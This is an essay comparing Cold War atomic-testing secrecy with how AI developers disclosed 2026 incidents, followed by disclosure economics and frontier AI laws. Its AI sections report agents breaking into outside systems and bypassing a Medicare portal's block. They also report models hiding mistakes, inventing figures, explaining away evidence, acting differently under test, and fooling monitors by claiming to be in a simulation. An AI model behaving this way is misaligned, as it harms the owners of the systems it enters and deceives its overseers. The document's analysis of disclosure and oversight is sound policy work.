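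The argument also fails to separate the tests from the silence about how to avoid their effects. A patriotic family could have accepted the tests as part of its contribution to national defence. It is very hard to imagine the same family agreeing not to be told if its milk became contaminated. Withholding that information did not help make a bomb work. At most it protected public support for the tests, and a family asked to give up its child's safety for that purpose would at least have wanted to hear the reasons.

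Opt-out schemes for organ donation raise the same difficulty. Supporters often say that people who have not objected presumably consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be better to defend such schemes directly, on the ground that a transplant does the recipient much good and the dead donor little harm. Officials could likewise have argued that the benefits of the tests justified the harm, without pretending that anyone had agreed, but they would then have had to say what the harm was.

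### Consent through elected representatives

Representation is the most serious substitute for individual consent, because governments use it to settle questions that affect everyone. Congress created the AEC and paid for the tests, and three presidents approved them. In the 1956 election campaign Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests, and he lost heavily to Eisenhower. Voters had many other reasons for their choice, but the public did have some say about testing.

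Secrecy weakens this kind of authorisation because voters cannot judge officials for things they do not know about. The Blog of the APA (2026) calls this a "knowledge deficit" and adds a second objection, that citizens should be co-authors of the policies they live under. But a complete ban on secrets would defeat some policies that citizens want, including nuclear deterrence. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, treats this as a conflict within democracy itself. He argues that citizens can openly debate and decide what kinds of facts officials may hide, for how long and under whose supervision, without knowing the facts themselves.

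Mokrosinska, by contrast, argues in *State Secrecy and Democracy* that secrecy can be a legitimate exercise of democratic authority rather than a suspension of it. This is plausible for bomb designs. Congress debated and passed the Atomic Energy Act in public, and the public knew that the government was keeping the designs secret. An American who voted in 1952 could reasonably be said to have accepted that arrangement.

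Citizens could not learn from any public law, however, that the AEC might withhold information about the health hazards of fallout to avoid panic or bad publicity, and the 1946 Act directed the agency to protect health. ACHRE found, more generally, that Cold War agencies had kept some of their basic rules on secrecy from the public, so the public could not debate them. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw secret papers but could not tell voters what they had learned, so voters could not punish them for ignoring it.

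Openness would not necessarily have protected the few sparsely populated counties that took the heaviest fallout near the site, because a fully informed national majority might still have chosen to put the risk there. Majorities often have to decide where dangerous things go, but the people who lose such a vote normally know that they have lost and can then ask for compensation, take precautions or leave.

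### Does consent give everyone a veto?

Many philosophers think that individual consent is the wrong test for public risks. Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, objects to extending informed consent from medicine to fields such as engineering and land-use planning. In a clinic the patient is known in advance and can refuse without stopping anyone else's treatment. With a large project it is often unclear who will be affected, and giving each of them a veto would be unrealistic. Hansson also objects that consent comes too late, because it asks people to accept or reject a finished plan when they should have had a part in making it.

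As a rough illustration of the veto problem, suppose each of the 4,500 people in St. George was 99.9 per cent likely to agree to a test and decided independently. The chance that all of them would agree is 0.999^4,500, or about 1 per cent. A rule that required everyone's consent would have ended atmospheric testing in Nevada, which some readers will count in its favour, but it would also stop most dams, airports and power stations, including some that make people safer overall. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

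This is a good objection to individual vetoes, but it does not justify deception. Onora O'Neill has argued that the real purpose of consent procedures is to protect people from deceit and coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main justifications for them. If she is right, people should still have that protection when consent procedures cannot be used. For example, a city that cannot adjust its water supply to each household's wishes can still tell every household what is in the water.

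People who know about a danger may organise against a project and stop it, as some officials probably feared. They would then be using the public's ordinary democratic powers, which are quite different from one household's power to veto the project by refusing consent.

A duty not to deceive would not by itself have stopped the AEC from firing its bombs without comment, because an agency that says nothing has not necessarily deceived anyone. O'Neill, in a book with Neil Manson, suggests that patients may not need to hear about every risk as long as they can easily get the information when they suspect abuse. That might work in a hospital, but it would have failed in St. George, where people could not see the radiation and the iodine would have decayed before they thought to ask.

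Residents therefore also needed the AEC to have a duty to warn them. The case for that duty doesn't depend on consent, but on the facts that the AEC had created the hazard, was often the only one with the measurements, and could have issued warnings at very little cost compared with the tests. The duty would not have given anyone a veto over testing, but it would have let families act on most of what mattered to them.

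### When withholding would be justified

Bok thinks a lie can sometimes be justified and proposes a test for deciding when. According to Fullinwider, a person tempted to lie should look for truthful alternatives, weigh the reasons on each side, and ask whether reasonable people would accept those reasons if they knew about them. Where possible, the person should consult others, including people with different loyalties, rather than just imagine their answer, because liars are too easily convinced by their own excuses.

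The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* contrasts Immanuel Kant, who had proposed a similar test, with the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that secrecy could sometimes make an act right that would be wrong in the open. Even Sidgwick's view would have given the AEC only limited help, since an act that is right only while it stays secret becomes much harder to defend once the files are open. The agency came closest to Bok's consultation in 1954, when its own advisers on biology and medicine told it to acknowledge the risks publicly.

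Information can itself do harm. Some patients develop a side effect because a doctor has told them to expect it, and most philosophers who have discussed these cases accept some withholding when the harm would be severe and unavoidable. A public warning can be a similar case if it causes panic. Suppose a warning would spare each of 4,500 people 0.6 r. On a common modern estimate of one cancer death for every 2,000 rad shared among a population, it would prevent one or two deaths, decades later. If the warning also set off a rush for the highway that killed three people, it would have been better to say nothing at the time.

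The defence that secrecy prevents panic succeeds if officials have good evidence that people would react dangerously, if the reaction would do more harm than the warning would prevent, and if no calmer wording or private briefing would avoid it. The defence applies only briefly, because people may stampede away from a fallout cloud overhead, but it is hard to see how a warning about contaminated milk could cause a stampede.

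The defence that secrecy prevented panic also needs care because some officials feared informed opposition instead. In 1963 researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected 22 patients with live cancer cells and did not tell them what the cells were, because they feared a "phobia" about the word cancer. Bromwich and Millum observe that this fear was itself evidence that the patients needed to know, since the researchers evidently thought that some might refuse. ACHRE found in the Cold War papers that some officials worried that the public would misunderstand and overreact, while others worried that it would understand perfectly well and stop supporting the programme.

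ACHRE accepted that in an intense national crisis the government should withhold information if releasing it could prevent a successful outcome. Bok would be more suspicious. In *Sissela Bok*, an interview with Bill Moyers, she warned that people are most tempted to let go of their principles "just for now" in a crisis. She also counted limits on secrecy among the basic moral principles, because without them nobody can tell whether a government is keeping to the others.

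Officials can convincingly plead emergency when a particular fact would help an enemy or wreck an urgent operation, and when they release whatever they can separate from it. They can report the dose in a town's milk, for example, without revealing the design of the bomb. They should also say that they are withholding something. Bromwich and Millum require this even when a researcher has a good reason to withhold information, such as someone else's privacy, so that the volunteer can decide whether to go ahead without it. If the AEC had told people in Nevada that it had measured the fallout but could not publish the figures, parents would at least have known to be careful.

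The secrecy must also end. Just before the AEC took over, an expert committee advised that disclosure was in the country's long-run interest, and by "long run" it meant years, not decades. Until the secrecy ends, officials must keep records good enough for a full account later, as ACHRE recommended. Open-air nuclear testing in Nevada continued, with interruptions, for more than eleven years, which is a long time to use one emergency as a reason for not telling people about fallout in milk.

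The strongest version of this defence supposes that honesty would have ended the tests and that the country would have been in real danger without them. If both were true, some deception might have been justified, at least on Sidgwick's view. But the evidence is against the first claim, since the government published an estimate of deaths from fallout in June 1962 and carried on testing. Defenders would also have to explain why a few officials were entitled to overrule a public that, by the defenders' own account, would have decided differently.

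**Uncertain science.** An official who does not know whether something is dangerous cannot disclose that it is. Bromwich and Millum's first researcher does nothing wrong by leaving out risks that nobody has discovered, and an early, mistaken alarm can do harm. But she also tells the volunteer that there may be unknown risks. When the science is uncertain, officials can justifiably withhold a firm conclusion while they check it, if they are really trying to find out, admit what they do not know and apply the same standard to good news as to bad. They should not wait for certainty before mentioning a simple precaution, as the last row of the family's table shows. In early 1951 the AEC could have told people in Rochester that their snow was radioactive, that it did not yet know how much this mattered, and that they might keep their children from eating it in the meantime.

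## What do AI developers know that the public does not?

Like the AEC, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, run the tests, keep the records and decide most of what the public hears about them. In 2026 several of them admitted, sometimes months afterwards, that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest, publish more about their own failures than the AEC usually did, and they often learn of a danger only after something has gone wrong.

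### What the companies hold

A developer can train and test a model for months before anyone outside uses it, and some models never leave the company. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models and data. A week later OpenAI added that the more capable model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Without the break-in, the public might never have learned that the prototype existed.

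Developers also know the results of their own tests, including tests of models they never release. Even an unreleased model can harm outsiders, as the Hugging Face prototype did.

AI developers' largest store of private information is their transcripts, the logs of what models wrote and did in training and tests. Developers can keep these logs without knowing everything in them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed some runs, and in August staff found a fourth case, from January.

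Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The scan found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked. But when Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the worst case because they accepted the model's written reasoning that it was only in a simulation.

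OpenAI's review is even larger. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data. Few outside scientists could afford to repeat that search even if OpenAI gave them the data.

### When people found out

The table gives the dates of the main cases of 2026, all of which involved models under test or evaluation. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

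| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent opens files on a Medicare portal in Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face, which did not know the source; 21 July, by OpenAI |
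| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still to reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic model breaks into further systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July, by the testing firm | By 18 September | 18 September, after a press report |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages released on 23 November. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent bypassed the portal's block on some of the information.

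OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn what had happened. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but waited at least 29 more days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff read the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. If OpenAI had written in mid-August, the agency could have taken the portal offline about a month sooner.

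OpenAI was not responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. Services Australia at first rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until 19 September. On 18 September, a minister's staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach, and the agency's security chief said he would ask the company to publish nothing without the government's agreement. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His disappointment was justified, but part of his own government had also delayed disclosing the breach.

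The agent seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records, and said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. More worryingly, nobody in Australia had noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might never have become known without his company's email.

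Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion on its own and announced it without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked that day whether its systems had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI staff asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that their own models had carried out the attack.

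It is debatable when OpenAI discovered the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble, and OpenAI's own technical report traced the behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards, but OpenAI had some relevant information weeks before anyone at Hugging Face could have used it.

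Once Anthropic knew of the three break-ins, it contacted the affected organisations within three days and told the public within six. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. But Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had gone public, and by then the earliest break-in was about three months old.

Google, by contrast, announced nothing about the Gemini break-ins until the Wall Street Journal had the story. Irregular, the Israeli firm that had run the tests, told Google about them at the end of July, and Google made sure the three hacked companies knew. It explained that the model had done no damage and had stopped in each case, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Google thought its safety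 checks had worked as intended.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping the three companies' names private, but a weaker one for complete silence. The same fault in Irregular's tests had affected several developers, and a model that guesses its way into a real company's system is useful evidence even if it then stops. Google also judged for itself whether its model had done any harm.

OpenAI had also kept quiet about an incident in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites. It confirmed its role only after Reuters broke the story in early September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that its leaders had known for weeks, and that the incident did not clearly fall under the European reporting rules OpenAI had signed up to.

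### System cards and incident reports

The main report that developers regularly publish is the system card, which covers a model's tests, abilities and risks and usually comes out with the model. These reports contain unflattering details. Anthropic reported in system cards that Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, and that Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for other users' passwords. In its later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic classed them as more severe cases of the same two problems: a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

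A careful reader of those cards could therefore have known what kind of problem might occur, but not how serious it would be. Anthropic didn't know either, since its pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

Disclosures can also come late. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted in September that it had often saved up examples of misbehaviour for a single report or for its next model's system card. A company that ties disclosure to product launches may report a problem months after finding it, and may never publish a card for a prototype it does not release.

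On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model does something its developers or users did not intend. Under the scheme, staff can publish a case before they have fixed the problem. OpenAI had discovered some of the six incidents on 25 May, sixteen weeks earlier, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the incidents to October 2025.

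The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. Waiting was defensible because Services Australia was still checking its systems. The reports show that models sometimes hide mistakes or invent figures, but OpenAI warned that they do not show how often. Readers cannot tell whether this happens once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion.

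### What employees may say

Employees can see some of what the system cards leave out. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* encourages them to report misconduct inside the company and protects those who do so in good faith from retaliation. But it also counts giving confidential information to outsiders without permission as misconduct, explicitly including media leaks. Under the September scheme, any employee can ask for a case of misalignment to be made public, but senior technical staff decide whether to do so.

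In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and claimed that people in the industry had good reason to think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Financial Express reports that several former employees of AI companies then spoke about their own resignations and fears. Former staff who keep their employer's secrets can share their opinions with the public, but not the test results behind them. The public then has to decide how far to trust them, much as residents near the Nevada site had to decide how far to trust the AEC.

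Anthropic made one useful exception when it agreed that its employees could share confidential information with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, for an investigation of the four break-ins. An employee who doubts the company's account can therefore tell an outsider who is allowed to see the evidence.

AEC staff had much less freedom to speak than AI company staff do, since they could go to prison for disclosing restricted data. An AI company's confidentiality rules are mainly private agreements with its staff. The threat of losing a job can still keep people quiet, but Coxon could publish his warning, while the AEC's John Bugher shared his doubts about a safe dose only with colleagues.

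### Four habits of the AEC

The AEC knew the radiation level in St. George but did not publish it in time for people to act on it. OpenAI's month of silence about Medicare is the closest match among the 2026 cases. Kwon told the hearing that staff had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. Eisenhower gave a similar reason in 1959 for holding back a Defense Department report on fallout.

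Security researchers normally don't publicise a weakness until the owner of the affected system has fixed it, because publicity would help attackers. That justifies a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the owner. Kwon accepted this, saying it was better to inform people "even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later break-in within 48 hours.

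In 1951 the AEC ruled out harm from radioactive snow in Rochester while it was still investigating. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins, in July, was also too reassuring. Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now thought the models had leaned towards concluding that the internet was simulated despite strong evidence against it.

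The companies' accounts also became more serious over time. In July Anthropic wrote that one model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. OpenAI wrote in July that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed passwords. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. Both companies had said in July that they were still investigating, which makes the early statements less misleading, but readers who saw only those statements were left with the impression that the incidents were milder than they were.

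Governments do the same. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on the day Albanese announced the Medicare breach, his deputy, Richard Marles, said it was important to "reassure the Australian public" that the impact was relatively minor, although a forensic investigation had only just begun. Marles may well have been right about the damage, and he also called the access unauthorised.

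In April Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave early access to about 50 companies and organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair their systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. Smaller organisations that ran the same kinds of software, including many hospitals, had to wait for whatever that group passed on.

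This resembles the AEC's private forecasts for film manufacturers, but the case for secrecy is much stronger. Publishing a list of weaknesses would have helped criminals attack the hospitals, while publishing a forecast of contaminated milk would not have helped anyone do more harm to the milk. The chosen firms could also repair software that everyone else used. Anthropic announced the programme publicly and later let its members share their findings.

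**Control of research.** Scientists in Utah needed the AEC's cooperation to study fallout properly, and researchers today need a developer's permission to read its transcripts. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face intrusion, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the review covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says the behaviour had emerged more than two months before. METR also had only partial access to company data, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The reviewers could establish a great deal about that week, including that roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack, but they were much less able to judge whether OpenAI should have anticipated it.

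### Where the comparison breaks down

The AEC told residents that their best action was not to worry, and it is hard to imagine it asking Congress to restrict its tests. By contrast, OpenAI wrote in September that the industry had not solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for binding national safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), and Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown.

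These warnings may also serve the companies. A developer that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and rules that a rich company can afford may keep out smaller rivals. A warning can still be true when it is self-interested. The larger problem is that the warnings are so general. Someone at Services Australia who read them all would have learned that agents sometimes break into websites, but not that one had broken into the Medicare portal. The AEC, at its best, did roughly the reverse when it told a town to go indoors but insisted that there was no danger.

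Outside reviewers now see more than the AEC's critics could. In 1963 Harold Knapp's colleagues at the AEC argued over whether the agency should publish his paper on milk. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, shared a draft of an internal critique, and let METR interview key staff. For the 2026 break-ins, METR's agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic has also published the log of its most serious case, so other researchers can check its interpretation.

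Some outsiders do not depend on the developer to tell them what happened. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The AEC faced no comparable outside check on its Nevada tests until independent scientists began measuring radioactivity in milk.

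Competition can also encourage disclosure. The AEC was the only American agency testing bombs, so no rival's admission could embarrass it. In July 2026 OpenAI's announcement followed Hugging Face's within five days. Two days later Anthropic began its own search, and before the end of the month Irregular had told the affected developers what was wrong with its tests. Competition does not always have this effect, since Google knew by then and still kept quiet for about seven weeks. A company may also fear that disclosure will make it look worse than a rival that searched less carefully.

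Late discovery also does less harm when the evidence lasts. Anthropic could read in August exactly what a model had done in January, while the iodine in St. George's milk left no such record. If a company keeps its transcripts, it can use them to warn the victims of a data theft, and outsiders can use them to check the company's account, though neither undoes the theft.

The most important difference between AI developers and the AEC is how much the developers themselves do not know. The AEC could predict fairly well how quickly fallout would decay, even when it misjudged where the wind would take it. Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single cause. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about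 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic published those figures but is unsure what they mean for the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

An AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, whereas fallout does not change when a Geiger counter measures it. A good test result may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests missed, and suspected that there might be more. An early version of the model had broken into real systems in January, but nobody at Anthropic found out until August.

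## Which disclosure rules could inform the public about AI risk?

In 2026 Anthropic announced most of its models' break-ins within a week of finding them, while Google did not disclose similar ones until a newspaper had the story. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when companies voluntarily reveal unwelcome facts, and their answer helps identify what the law needs to add.

### When silence gives the secret away

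In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers that a seller that knows the quality of its goods will usually reveal it, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality. The same reasoning applies to a developer that has tested a model for dangerous behaviour.

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with scores spread evenly. Each can publish its score or say nothing, and each wants the public to think its model is safe. If nobody publishes, the public assumes that every developer scores 50, the average. Any developer above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they do, the public can infer that the silent developers score below 50, and it assumes they score 25. Now every developer above 25 has a reason to publish, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from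 publishing, and the public can infer that score from its silence.

The argument depends on four conditions. Published scores must be true, because the seller in Milgrom's model can hide facts but cannot lie about them. Publishing must cost nothing, the audience must be suspicious of silence, and everyone must know that the developer has a score. At least two of these conditions failed near the Nevada Test Site in 1953, since residents could not check the AEC's reassurances and many did not know what it had measured.

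### When there may be nothing to reveal

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the last condition in a model where outsiders cannot tell whether a company has information, and a company without information cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose 300 of 400 developers have tested their models, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The 100 developers with scores below 33 keep quiet, and the other 200 publish. The public now sees 200 silent developers. Half are hiding scores that average about 17. The other half have no scores, and the public's best guess for their models is 50. The average for the silent group is therefore about 33.

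No developer has a reason to change its behaviour. The public assumes that a silent developer would score 33, so a developer with a score of 20 does better by staying silent and one with a score of 40 does better by publishing. The public can't tell the 100 developers with the worst results from the 100 that never tested.

If a fraction *q* of developers have a result, the lowest score that any of them publishes is

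100 × √(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *q*))

| Developers with a result | Scores they hide | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 75% | Below 33 | 50% |
| 96% | Below 17 | 80% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |

The more tests the public knows a developer has run, the less bad news the developer can hide. A law could therefore draw out information by requiring developers to run certain tests and state publicly that they had done so, even if it let them decide whether to publish the results.

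The model overstates how much the public can learn from what developers disclose, for two reasons. First, real developers have many results and can publish only the good ones, which looks like openness. Second, real audiences are less suspicious of silence than Dye assumed. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people thought too well of senders who stayed silent.

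Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller who must publish whatever its tests find may decide not to test. The AEC made a similar calculation when it decided not to test milk, for fear of alarming people. A good disclosure rule therefore has to require companies to look for problems as well as report them.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states are passing their own, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Three states have passed laws on frontier developers. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws mainly concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious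 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act, the code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, and two sets of voluntary promises.

| Rule and status | What developers disclose | To whom | How fast | What the public sees | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
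| California SB 53, in force | Safety framework, report on each released model, critical incidents, risks from internal use | The public for the first two, the state's Office of Emergency Services for the others | Model reports by release. Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk. Internal-use risks about every three months | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions. From 2027, a yearly anonymised report on incidents | State officials, with no required audit | $1 million per violation |
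| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | The public and a new state office | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Much the same, with yearly incident reports from 2028 | State officials, with no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | The public, the state's emergency agency and its attorney general | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Frameworks, model reports and at least a summary of each audit | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
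| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the code, incidents in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk | The AI Office, and often outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, voluntary | Results of internal and outside checks | A committee of the company's own board | No deadline | Nothing required | An outside auditor or evaluator, as well as company staff | None |
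| Embedded evaluators, voluntary | Access to the company's work | The evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | The evaluators | None |

As of December 2026, only California and the EU have binding rules in effect. The table's dates for Illinois are uncertain because sources disagree on when incident reporting starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the core duties, including incident reports, while a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft puts the start of incident reports a year earlier.

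California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), meets some of the economists' conditions. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings developers closer to the seller in Milgrom's model, who can hide facts but not lie. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so its ban would not have applied to an AEC official who had sound reasons to believe that fallout was harmless.

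The rule on redactions also helps. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years. Readers can then tell that the developer withheld something, which Dye's outsiders could not.

The fines are too small to have much effect by themselves. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the $1 million maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with at least 3 per cent under the EU rule. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature.

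### Which incidents count

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is a developer's loss of control of a model that leads to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

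Under that definition, OpenAI probably had no duty to report its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare portal, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around the portal's controls, not OpenAI's. Whether it had to report the Hugging Face break-in is less clear and would depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI. New York has copied the definition. The California and New York legislatures sensibly wanted officials to learn of disasters without being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but the incidents of 2026 were useful mainly as warnings of something worse.

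The EU's code is broader because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable within five days even if nobody is hurt. Even so, it did not clearly cover OpenAI's takeover of a German-language wiki.

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model entered. Their main deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so if nobody notices a break-in for seven months, the developer has not missed a deadline. New York's deadline is slightly harder to delay. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it does not yet understand everything about it.

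Models that a company keeps for itself are another gap. California requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and the prototype that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release. An earlier version of California's bill would also have made assessments of internal models public, but late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois will collect similar summaries, usually every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

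### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor can find out whether a silent company is hiding something. Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe each failure and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a draft of California's law included annual audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them.

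Lawyers disagree about how much of the Illinois audit the public will see. Levi and his colleagues write that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary" for the public and a report that officials can request. If Crowell & Moring are right, a developer could publish a favorable summary and keep any failures listed in the full report from the public.

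At a panel that Keith covered on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He represents companies that might prefer not to be audited, but he has a point, because a developer that carefully follows a weak safety plan can pass an audit that measures compliance.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, raised the conflict of interest in letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, but a developer still picks its auditor and can pick another the next year.

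There is good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories hired their own auditors, as was usual, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois may already charge large AI developers for the cost of running its law, and the legislature could use a similar charge to pay auditors chosen by the state. The benefit might be smaller for AI, because judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke.

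The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to much less, and a company could carry out every part of it without telling the public anything. Executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Better controls could still prevent accidents, and a board that has read an unfavourable audit cannot easily claim later not to have known about the problems.

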